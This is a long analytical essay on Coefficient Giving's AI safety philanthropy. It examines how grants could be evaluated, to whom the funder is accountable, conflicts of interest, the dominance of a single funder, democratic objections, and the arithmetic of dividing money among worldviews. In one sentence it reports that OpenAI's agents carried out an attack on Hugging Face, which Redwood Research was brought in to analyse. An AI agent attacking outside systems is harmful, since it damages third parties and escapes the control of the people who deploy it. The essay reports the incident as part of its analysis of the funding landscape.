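An evaluator could most easily start with careers, by comparing people whom MATS accepted with applicants it narrowly rejected. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second ended up in AI safety, the programme would have changed the careers of only about 20% of its fellows. Even that figure could overstate the programme's benefit, because a safety researcher at an AI company may also help the company build more powerful models.

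An evaluator could also check who uses the grantees' work. Governments and AI companies use some of the tests that Open Philanthropy funded in 2024 to measure whether models can help people carry out cyberattacks or create pandemics. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped to start, to analyse its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Both are signs that the work is useful to people responsible for AI. But a company might run a test and release the model anyway, and investigating one attack may not prevent the next.

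Laws are public and easy to count, but it is much harder to say who deserves credit for them. A weak law could also count as a win even if it used up the political support for a stronger one. Asking experts to rate past grants would reveal some of these problems, but many of the people who know the field best depend on the funder for money.

Spending is a poor measure of success because it would also rise if staff became less selective. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It calls these figures a proxy for finding more opportunities it is excited about, but says that moving money is not its goal.

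The most useful step would be to publish, when making a large grant, what would make it a hit and by when, and then let someone outside the organisation decide whether it happened. Coefficient Giving could still do this for its largest AI safety grant so far, the $160 million it recently approved for Resolution, a new alignment research group. The risk is that researchers would keep working towards the published target even after finding something more important to do.

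## To whom a risk-taking funder answers

No outsider appears to have evaluated the results of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants, so it matters who else can hold the organisation to account. Its donors can, because they can stop giving, and Tuna and Moskovitz make the final decision on how to divide their capital. The researchers and charities it funds often understand the work better than the donors do, but they can't replace the funder and may risk their income by complaining. The public has the least control because it can't vote the funder out, yet everyone bears the added danger if a safety grant speeds up the race to build powerful AI.

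A funder can answer well to one of these groups while failing the others. Staff who carry out a donor's wishes perfectly might still turn down the best researcher in a field for a bad reason, or expose strangers to a risk they never accepted.

### What Karnofsky gave up in return for hits

In his 2016 essay, Karnofsky set aside several rules that would have made grants easier for outsiders to check. Open Philanthropy did not expect to justify its grants fully in writing, because he feared that such a requirement would lead staff to avoid grants that were complicated to justify. His example was macroeconomic stabilisation policy, the measures that governments and central banks use to limit recessions. The staff had formed their views over years of discussion with experts, and he thought parts of the subject lacked funders partly because it was so hard to explain.

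Open Philanthropy therefore separated the decision on a grant from its public explanation. Staff argued for the grant in an internal document. Once the decision-makers had approved the basic ideas, other staff rewrote the document for publication. This kept worries about publicity out of the decision, but readers usually saw the reasoning too late to influence the outcome.

The essay also favoured few decision-makers. In 2016 Tuna and Karnofsky had to approve every recommendation. In the long term, Karnofsky wanted the person who knew most about a cause to largely set its strategy and choose its grants. That person would consult widely but decide alone how much weight to give the advice. This makes it clear who is responsible for a mistake, though only people inside the organisation can do anything about it.

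### Friends as advisers and grantees

Karnofsky also declined to put "extremely high weight" on avoiding conflicts of interest or intellectual bubbles, in which like-minded people reinforce each other's views. Open Philanthropy hired specialists partly for their connections, so they were often friends with the best advisers and grantees. Many staff, including Karnofsky, belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to help others. He shared a house with friends from the movement.

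He argued that if his friends could neither advise him nor apply for money, he would lose some of the people whose opinions he valued most. He expected a few projects to do most of the good, so missing even one of them could greatly reduce the total.

The $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 shows how close these ties could be. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI at the time and also advised Open Philanthropy. They probably understood OpenAI better than any independent adviser could have, and they had an obvious interest in its success.

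Karnofsky listed five safeguards. Staff would always tell decision-makers about any relevant connections, and would look hard for opposing views and the best counterarguments. Where practical, key staff would understand the most important issues themselves rather than rely on friends. They would ask how their relationships might be distorting their judgement, and get input from colleagues without such ties. After taking these steps, he was still willing to recommend a grant that many of his friends strongly supported and few other people cared about.

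These safeguards operate entirely inside the organisation. Disclosure also helps less when the decision-maker has the same friends as the applicant, and Karnofsky was one of the two people who had to approve every grant. He could have avoided this risk and still used his friends' ideas by letting them propose and explain projects while someone without ties made the decision. Open Philanthropy asked people without ties for their input but did not promise them the final say.

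In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about its staff's personal relationships with partner organisations, and it edited the 2016 essay accordingly. The footnote recording the change gives no reason, though privacy is a plausible one. After the change, outsiders had to trust that staff had told the decision-makers about their friendships. Coefficient Giving's current account of hits-based giving does not discuss conflicts of interest, though the organisation may still have internal rules on them.

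Moskovitz also had a financial tie to Anthropic, having invested in its $124 million funding round in 2021. Forbes India put the couple's stake at about $500 million in November 2025. They had moved it into a non-profit vehicle early that year, and Tuna said they wanted to put any large return into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The move removes the prospect of personal profit, but the couple's philanthropy still has more to spend if Anthropic prospers, and part of that philanthropy funds research into the dangers of models like Anthropic's. At $500 million, the stake was only about 2% of the roughly $21 billion in Moskovitz's fortune and the foundation, so it gave them little reason to favour the company.

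### When one funder supports most of a field

These problems are more serious when one funder dominates, because an applicant it wrongly rejects has few other places to go. Suppose the only funder in a field mistakenly rejects 40% of good researchers. Those researchers get no money. If there were three funders with the same error rate who judged independently, all three would reject only about 6% of good researchers (0.4³). If the three relied on the same advisers, the figure would stay close to 40%.

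*Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* puts Open Philanthropy's share of the money for building the effective altruism movement at around 70% in 2023. Its share of AI safety funding may be different, but some of the other funders in that field have depended on it too. According to Longterm Wiki's *EA Funds organisational update*, Open Philanthropy paid all the operating costs of EA Funds and a substantial part of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants. That fund is a natural place for AI safety researchers to apply if Open Philanthropy turns them down. To reduce this dependence, Open Philanthropy offered to match other people's donations two to one, though two-thirds of the combined money would still have been its own.

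The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is a more independent alternative that uses outside recommenders to help choose its grants. One of them, Zvi (2025), reported in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that there were more good applications than the fund could support and too little time to investigate them seriously. A researcher whom Coefficient Giving rejects can apply there, but may not get a careful review.

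Depending on a funder also discourages grantees from criticizing it. A group with a $2 million budget might get 70% of its money from one funder. If publishing a criticism raises the chance of losing that money by five percentage points, the group's expected loss is $70,000, while most of the benefits go to other people. Grantees can be discouraged even if the funder never punishes anyone, because they only have to think that it might.

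Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had an experience of this kind when they wrote a paper criticising the study of existential risk. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer described losing friends, collaborators and mentors over it. One dispute was about whether funders would stop supporting the pair and their institutions. Her account is good evidence that people in the field feared losing funding, but it does not show that a funder retaliated.

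Some grantees do give critics a platform. In July 2026 the magazine Asterisk hosted a debate between Berger and Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist and leading critic of large foundations. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* discloses that Coefficient Giving funds the magazine, which keeps full control over what it publishes.

Recent critics also complain that the money supports too narrow a range of views. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that only a few advocacy organisations work on AI safety policy in Washington, that most of them think similarly about tactics, and that they have strong incentives to protect their positions. If he is right, a policy expert with a different strategy could struggle to get support even when money is plentiful.

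The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* makes the much harsher charge that a network of funders, charities and political groups planned a campaign for a government slowdown of AI. Much of its evidence consists of shared donors, past jobs and accounts on an effective altruism forum. These links show that people know each other or draw on the same money, not that anyone directed them. But when one organisation funds so much of a field, almost any expert in it has such a link, so opponents can easily dismiss honest work as part of a campaign.

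### The democratic objection

Reich objects to large-scale philanthropy because it turns private wealth into public influence. Pocket's *Against Big Philanthropy* quotes him calling such philanthropy "unaccountable, non-transparent, donor-directed, perpetual, and tax-subsidized". In the debate with Berger, he said that Bill Gates watched a documentary about a foreign school curriculum while exercising, liked it, and decided to launch a pilot in the United States. Reich said he also has ideas about education when he exercises, but doesn't have the money to try them out on a public school system.

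Only part of Reich's description fits Tuna and Moskovitz. They plan to give away most of their fortune in their lifetimes, so their foundation is unlikely to be perpetual. But they direct the money, and American tax law favours such gifts. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that taxpayers cover up to 73 cents of every dollar an ultra-wealthy American donates. Berger accepts that the tax system is badly skewed, noting that donors avoid capital gains tax on shares that have risen in value and that people who don't itemise their deductions get no subsidy.

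Berger mainly replied that giving at any scale expresses a person's idea of a good world. He began his career helping people decide where to give a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, and he sees large donations as an extension of that. Reich answered that people may express their convictions, but that this doesn't entitle them to a tax subsidy and protection from scrutiny. Reich seems right about the subsidy, but his answer would not justify stopping someone from giving away their own money without a subsidy.

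Cremer and Kemp apply a similar objection to existential risk, where the consequences could fall on everyone. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that existing methods for studying such risks were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. In the 2024 version, they argue that the dominant approach defines an existential risk as the loss of a vast amount of future value. That definition relies on utilitarian, longtermist and transhumanist beliefs (transhumanists favour using technology to transform human beings). Most people do not share this set of beliefs, so Cremer and Kemp consider it undemocratic to define the dangers facing humanity by them.

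A funder strengthens whichever definition it pays researchers to use, so the objection applies to Open Philanthropy even though it never forced its views on anyone. The objection is strongest against grants that make sense only if the distant future outweighs other considerations, since the case for protecting people alive today doesn't depend on that belief.

After the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, Cremer argued in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) that institutions must restrain excessive risk-taking because well-meaning individuals will not do so reliably. Her warning applies to Karnofsky's safeguards against bias, which depend on staff noticing and admitting how their friendships affect them. FTX is an imperfect comparison, though, because it involved fraud and Karnofsky had explicitly ruled out deception.

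The 2023 essay *Doing EA Better* proposed that effective altruists should make funding decisions collectively within five years, an idea Cremer had put forward earlier. *The EA community does not own its donors' money* quotes both proposals and calls large-scale democratic control of the funds "at best confused and at worst highly destructive". Also, if members of the movement voted on grants, the funder would answer to the people who receive much of the money, while the wider public would still have no vote.

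### Reich's case for foundations

Reich does not want to abolish large foundations, and in the debate he recommended Coefficient Giving to newly rich donors. He thinks foundations can justify their existence through what he calls discovery, by paying for long experiments that companies and elected politicians would not fund. According to CSIP's review of his book *Just Giving*, he also gives foundations the role of promoting justice between generations.

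On this view the foundation should test an idea, gather evidence and then ask a democratic public to adopt what works. Some of the AI safety grants fit this description well, such as those that funded tests of dangerous capabilities. The American and British governments now use some of these tests. Berger told Smith that government safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that philanthropy can train experts whom regulators may later hire.

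Paying for advocacy is harder to defend in this way. Reich warned that the danger of plutocracy grows when philanthropists try to change public policy, though he accepts such work if a legislature must approve the result. The discovery argument also requires evidence for the public to judge. A government can examine a test of an AI model but not a catastrophe that never happened. Reich said that bets on events 300 years away are largely guesswork, and that Coefficient Giving may in some respects have strayed too far from measuring its effectiveness.

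A sceptic could add that long experiments don't need billionaires, because small donors can pool their money, as they did through the March of Dimes to pay for Salk's polio vaccine. But polio frightened ordinary families, whereas few people had heard of AI risk when Open Philanthropy began to fund it. Berger makes the same point about a malaria vaccine, because the people who need it don't vote in American elections and have too little money to interest drug companies. Future generations are in a similar position. The argument is weaker for AI regulation today, because citizens can already vote on it and will live with the results.

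Legal control may also matter less than Reich's list suggests. Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to one of his essays, compares foundations with federal judges, who respond to public opinion even though voters can't remove them. Public perception was one of the reasons Tuna gave for moving the Anthropic stake, an example of such informal pressure.

### What consensus would cost

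Coefficient Giving still defends deciding on grants without consensus. It argues that if a committee of seasoned professionals launched every startup, there would be many solid businesses and few breakthroughs. Whether this justifies letting one enthusiast decide depends on how much harm the bad grants do.

Suppose five specialists independently assess 100 proposals that cost $1 million each. Five are promising and would each do $20 million worth of good on average, while the other 95 would achieve nothing. Each specialist backs a promising proposal 30% of the time and a poor one 10% of the time.

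| Rule | Promising grants made | Poor grants made | Net benefit if poor grants are harmless | Net benefit if each poor grant does $1 million of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist's support is enough | 4.2 | 38.9 | $40 million | $1 million |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.8 | 0.8 | $15 million | $14 million |

A funder whose failures cost only its own money should accept many of them to catch nearly all the promising projects. If each failure also does modest harm to other people, requiring majority approval is much better. Karnofsky's argument is therefore strong for a laboratory study that will at worst find nothing, but weaker for a political campaign that might provoke a backlash or a grant that might help an AI company move faster.

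As part of her proposal, Cremer suggested starting with small pots of money in a safe cause area and distributing each one by a different collective method. A hits-based funder has little reason to refuse this experiment, because it would risk little and could show whether groups really do reject the best ideas.

### Other donors, and where their money comes from

As more donors enter the field, a refusal from any one funder should matter less. So far, the donors Coefficient Giving has attracted have done little to solve this problem in AI safety. When Open Philanthropy took that name, the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million in two years, mostly to global health. These gifts have also made the organisation's work harder to follow. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy warned that its public grants database generally left out money from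 other donors and gave an "increasingly inaccurate picture", and that it might have to discontinue the database.

Much larger sums may come from the AI companies. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic went public at a value of $1.5 trillion in late 2026. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, or about five times what Moskovitz and Good Ventures had a year earlier. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Berger expects the OpenAI Foundation, which accounts for roughly half of the new money, not to defer to Coefficient Giving at all, but he thinks some of the other donors may sometimes listen.

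Some of the new donors may still judge projects in much the same way. *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* (Spear's) cites a count of more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees who have pledged a tenth of their wealth through Giving What We Can, which is closely aligned with effective altruism. They also owe their wealth to a company that safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. A group that relied on Anthropic's shareholders instead would find it harder to publish a damaging report about Anthropic.

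The money could also disappear all at once. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were also heavily exposed to AI. If so, a researcher with four funders could lose them all in the same crash. A commenter replied that money for AI safety might matter much less then, which is plausible if a slowdown in AI caused the crash.

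### Which objections come from betting on hits

Reich's objection to Tuna and Moskovitz's power and the tax subsidy would remain even if they had spent everything on malaria nets, so it applies to any large foundation.

With bed nets, the problem of friends and private reasoning would mostly disappear, because outsiders could check the nets against trials and health surveys. They can't check long shots this way. If a funder thinks a friend's kind of project succeeds 80% of the time and the true rate is 40%, about ten grants will usually expose the mistake. If it thinks the rate is 2% and the true rate is 1%, it has also overestimated the value by a factor of two, but it would need roughly 800 grants to find out. Hits-based giving therefore needs stricter conflict-of-interest rules than ordinary giving, although Karnofsky used it to argue for looser ones.

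A hits-based funder is especially likely to have grantees that depend on it, because it looks for causes that others neglect and so often becomes the main source of money in the fields it helps to build. Coefficient Giving sometimes makes grants that last several years, so that organisations can hire with confidence. Such grants also give organisations less to fear from publishing criticism of their funder.

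## Why a funder that accepts risk would still divide its money

Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk-neutral, yet it funded malaria nets, hen welfare and AI safety at the same time. A risk-neutral funder seems to have reason to put all its money into the worldview that promises the most good per dollar. Karnofsky argued that dividing the money among worldviews can itself maximise expected value, and that working in many causes also has practical benefits.

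### The case for a single bet

Karnofsky began with the case against his own policy of dividing money among worldviews. He thought that with perfect information, some worldviews would probably be much better guides to giving than others. Suppose one worldview has only a 1% chance of being right, but giving guided by it does 10,000 times as much good as any alternative if it is. That giving is still about 100 times as good in expectation. The best worldview to act on may therefore be one the funder thinks is probably wrong. Some people argue that the far future should come first even if there is a 99% chance the arguments for this are misguided, because so much is at stake if they are sound.

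Karnofsky replied that his uncertainty was of a different kind. He could imagine any of several worldviews coming out best if he and his colleagues reasoned better about the information they already had, partly because reasonable people knew the arguments for each one and still rejected it. He found this hard to model formally, but compared his reasoning to cluster thinking, his term for weighing several lines of argument separately and limiting how much any one can affect the decision, however large the numbers involved. Overall, he thought the plausible worldviews were "in the same ballpark of expected value".

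The expected-value argument for diversification depends on that judgement and on returns diminishing so steeply that a funder who backs only one worldview would end up paying for much weaker projects.

### Ten worldviews, one of them five times as good

Karnofsky illustrated the argument with a funder who has ten equal sums of money and ten worldviews to choose from. One sum does 5 units of good if it goes to the best worldview and 1 unit if it goes to any of the other nine. Giving a worldview ten times the money does only twice the good. Putting all ten sums behind the best worldview produces 5 × 2 = 10 units, while giving one sum to each produces 5 + (9 × 1) = 14. The equal split does more good, so the funder does not have to dislike risk to prefer it.

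An equal split is still not the best one. Karnofsky did not calculate the best split, but it follows from his assumptions if every tenfold increase in money doubles the good. A worldview that receives x sums then produces

w · x^0.301

units of good, where w is 5 for the best worldview and 1 for the others, and 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. The funder should move money around until the last dollar does equally well everywhere. The last dollar's value is proportional to w · x^(−0.699), so each worldview should get money in proportion to w^(1/0.699). That comes to 10 for the best worldview and 1 for each of the others. The best one gets 10/19 of the money, or about 53%, each of the others gets about 5%, and the total is about 15.7 units.

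The same formula shows what happens when the best worldview is further ahead:

| How many times as good the best worldview is | Units if it gets everything | Units from an equal split | Units from the best split | Its share in the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 11 | 11.2 | 23% |
| 5 | 10 | 14 | 15.7 | 53% |
| 10 | 20 | 19 | 24.5 | 75% |
| 100 | 200 | 109 | 201.7 | 98.8% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,009 | 2,000.6 | 99.95% |

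An equal split beats a single bet only if the best worldview is less than nine times as good as the rest. When it is 1,000 times as good, even the best split adds only 0.03% to what a single bet achieves. Karnofsky acknowledged that a difference of orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. In his comparison of hen campaigns with malaria nets, the difference could be that large, depending on how much a hen matters.

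The formula also slightly exaggerates the case for spreading money thinly. It makes the first few dollars in any cause extremely valuable, so every worldview gets something. In practice, the best grant available under a weak worldview may be worse than the last grant under a strong one, in which case the weak worldview should get nothing.

Coefficient Giving now treats diminishing returns as a secondary argument, and says the argument has less force if one worldview looks overwhelmingly stronger. Its main argument is that worldviews often can't be compared in a common unit.

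### What uncertainty adds

Karnofsky thought that uncertainty strengthened the case for splitting, and he changed the example to show how. Suppose two of the funder's estimates are wrong. One of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, would really produce 1,000 units from a single sum, and another would produce nothing. An equal split now yields at least 1,008 units, because it is certain to fund the 1,000-unit worldview. Giving everything to the worldview that looks best yields about 208 on average, so the equal split does nearly five times as much good.

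This result comes mainly from expected values and diminishing returns, not from the danger of a single bet. The favourite has a 10% chance of being worth 1,000, an 80% chance of being worth 5 and a 10% chance of being worth nothing, so its expected value per sum is 104. By the same calculation, each of the others has an expected value of 100.8. The favourite now looks only 3% better than the others instead of five times as good, and with diminishing returns a nearly equal split is best.

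The example assumes that every worldview is equally likely to be the hidden winner. Suppose instead that only the favourite has a 10% chance of being worth 1,000. Its expected value is then 104.5 while the others stay at 1, and the best split gives it about 99% of the money. Many long-termists would say this is more realistic, because only their worldview has stakes that large. If they are right, uncertainty favours concentrating the money. Karnofsky avoided that conclusion by refusing to let one argument with very large stakes settle the matter, which is a judgement about how to reason rather than a result of the arithmetic.

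A contributor to the forum thread *Post on maximizing EV by diversifying w declining marginal* explains diversification without appealing to uncertainty. Suppose cause A does more good per dollar than cause B at first, but its returns fall faster. A funder with enough money should fund A until the next dollar would do more good in B, then switch. Uncertainty about the facts makes it harder to tell when to switch, but it does not remove the reason to switch. In 2016, Karnofsky described much the same practice at Open Philanthropy, which funded each cause until returns were diminishing strongly or were clearly worse than elsewhere, whichever came first.

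The argument for dividing the money fails without diminishing returns. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* considers a choice between two causes whose value per dollar is uncertain but does not fall as spending rises. A funder who maximises expected value puts everything into the cause with the higher expected value, however uncertain that value is. A funder who still wants to split the money must have some other aim, such as minimising the largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between the good the funder did and the good it could have done. If no cause can do harm, this aim leads the funder to divide money in proportion to the most good each cause could do per dollar. But nobody knows those maximum values, so the funder has to make them up.

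The essay also considers a funder who dislikes risk, and one reader objected with an example. A donor can either take a 60% chance of helping two people or help one of them for certain, chosen by a coin toss. A donor who dislikes risk enough will choose the certain option. But both people would prefer the first option, because it gives each of them a 60% chance of being helped instead of 50%. This is a good reason for a philanthropist to stay risk-neutral and look for a different argument for diversifying.

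Berger has been relaxed about the lack of a rigorous justification. In an interview that the essay quotes, he said he trusts philosophy "a little bit less" than people who would find this a devastating objection.

The essay's simulations also suggest that funders who do not know their exact returns can simply divide their money in proportion to their best guess of each cause's value. In Karnofsky's original example, this gives the best worldview 36% of the money and produces about 15.5 units, almost as much as the best split.

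### Does ten times the money do only twice the good?

Karnofsky presented this ratio as a rough way to quantify an intuition and gave no data for it. How much a funder diversifies depends heavily on the ratio.

Economists use a number called η to describe how quickly returns diminish. When spending rises tenfold, the last dollar does 1/10^η as much good as before. Karnofsky's ratio implies an η of about 0.7, but Open Philanthropy later used other values. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, it modelled GiveWell's returns in 2021 with an η of 0.375, which means ten times the money does 4.2 times the good. It later wrote that it tended to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. That corresponds to an η of 1, where each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good.

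Applying these curves to the ten worldviews gives very different splits:

| Curve | Value of the last dollar after a tenfold increase | Best worldview's share if it is 5 times as good | Share if it is 100 times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's returns (η = 0.375) | 42% of what it was | 89% | More than 99.9% |
| Karnofsky's intuition (η ≈ 0.7) | 20% | 53% | 98.8% |
| Logarithmic (η = 1) | 10% | 36% | 92% |

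With the GiveWell curve, Karnofsky's comparison reverses. Putting all the money behind the best worldview produces 21 units, while splitting it equally still produces 14. With the logarithmic curve, there is a case for substantial diversification even when one worldview is 20 or 30 times as good as the others. If it is 100 times as good, the others get little money under any of the three curves.

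Such curves can arise when the cost-effectiveness of the available projects follows a Pareto distribution and the funder pays for the best projects first. If the distribution has exponent a, then η equals 1/a. Karnofsky's ratio corresponds to an exponent of about 1.4 and the GiveWell curve to about 2.7. Returns fall fastest in fields where a few projects are far better than the rest, because the funder soon runs out of them.

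Such fields also suit hits-based giving, but a funder can pay for the best projects first only if it can recognise them, and hits-based funders assume they mostly can't. If staff could not rank proposals at all, the hundredth grant would look as promising as the first, and returns would not diminish. How quickly returns diminish therefore depends on how unequal projects look in advance, and they usually look less unequal than they turn out to be. So a hits-based funder should expect its returns to fall more slowly than a list of past hits would suggest.

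Karnofsky's intuition was also about single causes, such as farm animal welfare, but his example applied it to whole worldviews. A funder whose worldview favours preventing catastrophes can move from AI research to AI policy, and then to biosecurity, as the best projects in each run out. Returns to the worldview as a whole therefore fall more slowly than returns to any one cause, which is a reason to concentrate funding more than his example implies.

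Nobody knows which curve fits research. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose model Open Philanthropy cited for its logarithmic default, was also unsure. He pointed out that a funder could find many mediocre research projects, especially if it advertised that it was willing to pay for them.

### AI safety at a billion dollars a year

Karnofsky estimated in 2016 that tens of millions of dollars a year, for about a decade, could probably fund the best opportunities in a cause such as AI risk and help the field grow. He expected strongly diminishing returns from giving much more. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone and was on track to commit more than $1 billion for the year.

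If the best opportunities had run out at $50 million a year and nothing else had changed, this twentyfold increase would multiply the good done by only about 2.5 under Karnofsky's ratio. The last dollar would do about an eighth as much good as the last dollar at $50 million.

But a fixed curve leaves out a funder's ability to improve its later opportunities by spending money and time now. Berger wrote that a lack of talent and strategic clarity held back the early AI grantmaking. By early 2025, his organisation believed that technical safety research had enough useful directions and that the main shortages were money and talent. Grants made years earlier had helped train researchers and build organisations that could use larger sums. Berger also wrote that many of the best grants had been far above the bar for funding, but that staff first had to recruit a founder or help create the organisation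 that would receive the money.

Spending on AI safety still shows signs of diminishing returns. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* claims that its staff can typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. That suggests Good Ventures has already paid for many of the best projects open to it. The gap is an imperfect measure of diminishing returns, though, because some of those opportunities are in areas Good Ventures is not well placed to support, and some of the benefit comes from having a wider group of funders.

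In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a reader who sometimes chooses grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. The Coefficient Giving staff member who wrote the post replied that a group might do some good with more money and still fall short of Coefficient Giving's bar for funding. Returns have diminished when the remaining projects are useful but do less good than those already funded.

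This is hard to separate from a shortage of staff. The same staff member expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and said that without the hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. In that case, extra money for AI safety achieves little in the short run, even if there are excellent projects to fund. This is a reason to spend some of it now on causes that need less staff time per dollar, such as GiveWell's charities, and also to hire more grantmakers. As they start work, the case for moving money elsewhere weakens.

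Returns also depend on what other donors spend. WFTV cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. Only part of that would go to AI safety. If that part doubled the field's budget and Karnofsky's ratio held, the last dollar spent on AI safety would do 38% less good, and Coefficient Giving would have more reason to fund causes the new donors ignored.

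His 2016 estimate of how much money the cause could use now looks much too low. His ratio may still be roughly right at today's scale, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of η for AI safety.

### What the practical arguments justify

Karnofsky also wrote that working in several causes has benefits that don't depend on this ratio. Most of them come from having a programme of any size in a cause, so they justify a small programme but not a large share of the budget.

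**Option value** is the benefit of being ready to change course. Karnofsky expected his views to change, and a funder that already has staff and contacts in a cause can expand there quickly. Suppose a funder spends $1 billion a year on its favourite cause, and there is a 10% chance that another cause will look twice as good in ten years. If the funder starts from nothing, it needs three years to build a programme there. Ignoring diminishing returns, the delay loses as much good as $3 billion would do in the old favourite, or $300 million worth after multiplying by the 10% probability. Keeping a programme open at $10 million a year for ten years costs $100 million, so it is worthwhile even if it achieves nothing in the meantime. At $100 million a year, the programme would cost $1 billion, so the good it did along the way would have to justify most of the spending.

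Berger, for example, spent most of his career at the organisation on global health and wellbeing, and at first doubted that work on AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. He now thinks rapid progress in AI will most likely continue. If the organisation had followed his early best guess, it would have had to build an AI team much later, in competition with companies that offer safety researchers millions of dollars a year.

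Even a small programme needs committed people. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time person on a cause, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give informed feedback. He expected rapidly diminishing returns from adding more people.

**Lessons from one cause** can improve work in another. Staff can see what kinds of organisation exist in a mature field and then help build them in a new one. They can also apply what they learn from causes with quick results to catastrophic risks, where feedback is scarce. In a recent example from Berger, the technical AI safety team simplified its approval process to make grants faster, and other teams considered doing something similar. Staff need to make real grants to learn such things, but the grants don't have to be very large.

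**Recruitment and public image** are weaker reasons. Karnofsky thought that variety made the organisation a more interesting place to work, especially when one cause made little progress for years, but he said this alone would not justify diversification. He also hoped that familiar causes would help journalists understand the motives behind the strange ones, and a modest health programme could do that.

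**Appeal to other donors** may justify larger programmes in other causes. Karnofsky argued that an organisation working only on its best guess would mostly be useful to donors who shared that guess. Outside donors have so far given mostly to global health, and an organisation devoted only to AI would have had little to offer them. Coefficient Giving needs experienced staff and a record of good grants to advise such donors well, so a token programme would not be enough. But the case for keeping a programme open to attract them still depends on how much good their money does in that cause.

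A funder also needs several substantial programmes for its **track record** to be informative. If it backs ten independent causes, each with a 20% chance of a hit, it has an 89% chance of at least one, so having none would be a warning. Karnofsky admitted that this benefit was limited, because the organisation would still be making few bets and would use similar reasoning for all of them. A hit in housing policy is also weak evidence that the same funder is right about AI.

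A funder could accept nearly all of these arguments and still concentrate its money. With a budget of $1 billion, it could run nine programmes of $10 million each and put the other $910 million into its favourite cause. Under Karnofsky's ratio, that $910 million would do only about 3% less good there than the full budget would. A more even split is justified only if the worldviews have similar expected value or the funder accepts the moral arguments for diversification.

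### Which donors should diversify

Karnofsky did not think worldview diversification made sense for an individual giving $100 a year, or even $100,000. Such a donor gives too little for diminishing returns to matter. In a field that already spends $1 billion a year, another $100,000 lowers the value of the last dollar by less than 0.01% under his ratio. A risk-neutral donor who thinks the other causes are even 1% worse should therefore give everything to the cause that looks best.

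Individual donors also get few of the practical benefits of dividing their money. They have no staff to recruit and no programmes that take years to build, and they can give to a different charity next year. If small donors each back a different best guess, together they will fund many causes even though none of them diversifies.

The larger a donation is compared with the field it enters, the more it lowers the value of further donations there. When philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on lead exposure, another $10 million would have lowered the value of the last dollar by about a third, compared with less than 1% in a billion-dollar field. A donor with $10 million a year might therefore have good reason to give only part of it to lead and look for a second cause, while a donor who preferred AI safety could give it the whole sum.

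Karnofsky acknowledged that even a very large donor should not diversify if it is highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. A billionaire who thinks AI safety is 1,000 times as valuable as the alternatives has no expected-value reason to fund them on any scale, and diminishing returns could not justify a substantial split unless that estimate changed.

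## Worldviews that cannot be measured in the same units

A funder that thinks AI safety is 1,000 times as valuable as malaria nets needs a unit that measures both. Coefficient Giving doubts that such a unit exists for many of its largest choices, and now considers this the most compelling reason to divide its money.

In 2016 Karnofsky argued for worldview diversification first from diminishing returns, then added as a caveat that there might be no meaningful way to compare the good done under different worldviews. Open Philanthropy's 2018 update listed four problems with ranking every grant on one scale, starting with the lack of a common unit. Diminishing returns were not on the list. Coefficient Giving now starts with moral pluralism, by which it means that worldviews can differ in what they value as well as in how much they value it.

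The argument from diminishing returns justifies a substantial split only if the worldviews are fairly close in expected value. If the worldviews cannot be compared at all, nobody can show that one is far ahead, so the pluralist argument still holds even when the stakes look wildly unequal. In relying on the pluralist argument, Coefficient Giving accepts that it will not maximise impact by any single standard and that many philosophers would dispute its reasons.

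### The worldviews in 2018 and now

Karnofsky built the 2018 worldviews from two disagreements, one about animals and one about the future.

An animal-inclusive view assigns at least 1% of a human's moral weight to most of the fish, birds and mammals that a funder could help, while a human-centric view in effect assigns them none. People might hold the second view because they distrust guesses about moral weight, or because they think humans have special obligations to one another.

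A long-termist view judges grants by how much they improve the odds of a good long-run future for civilisation. By Karnofsky's definition, long-termists believe that adding a happy person who would not otherwise have existed is worth at least 1% as much as making someone's life go well instead of badly. They also believe that funders can reasonably act on estimates of how their grants change the chances of a vast and flourishing future. A near-termist view counts only the good that someone could in principle observe within about 50 years. Another near-termist view counts future generations, but only up to 10 to 100 times the number of people alive today.

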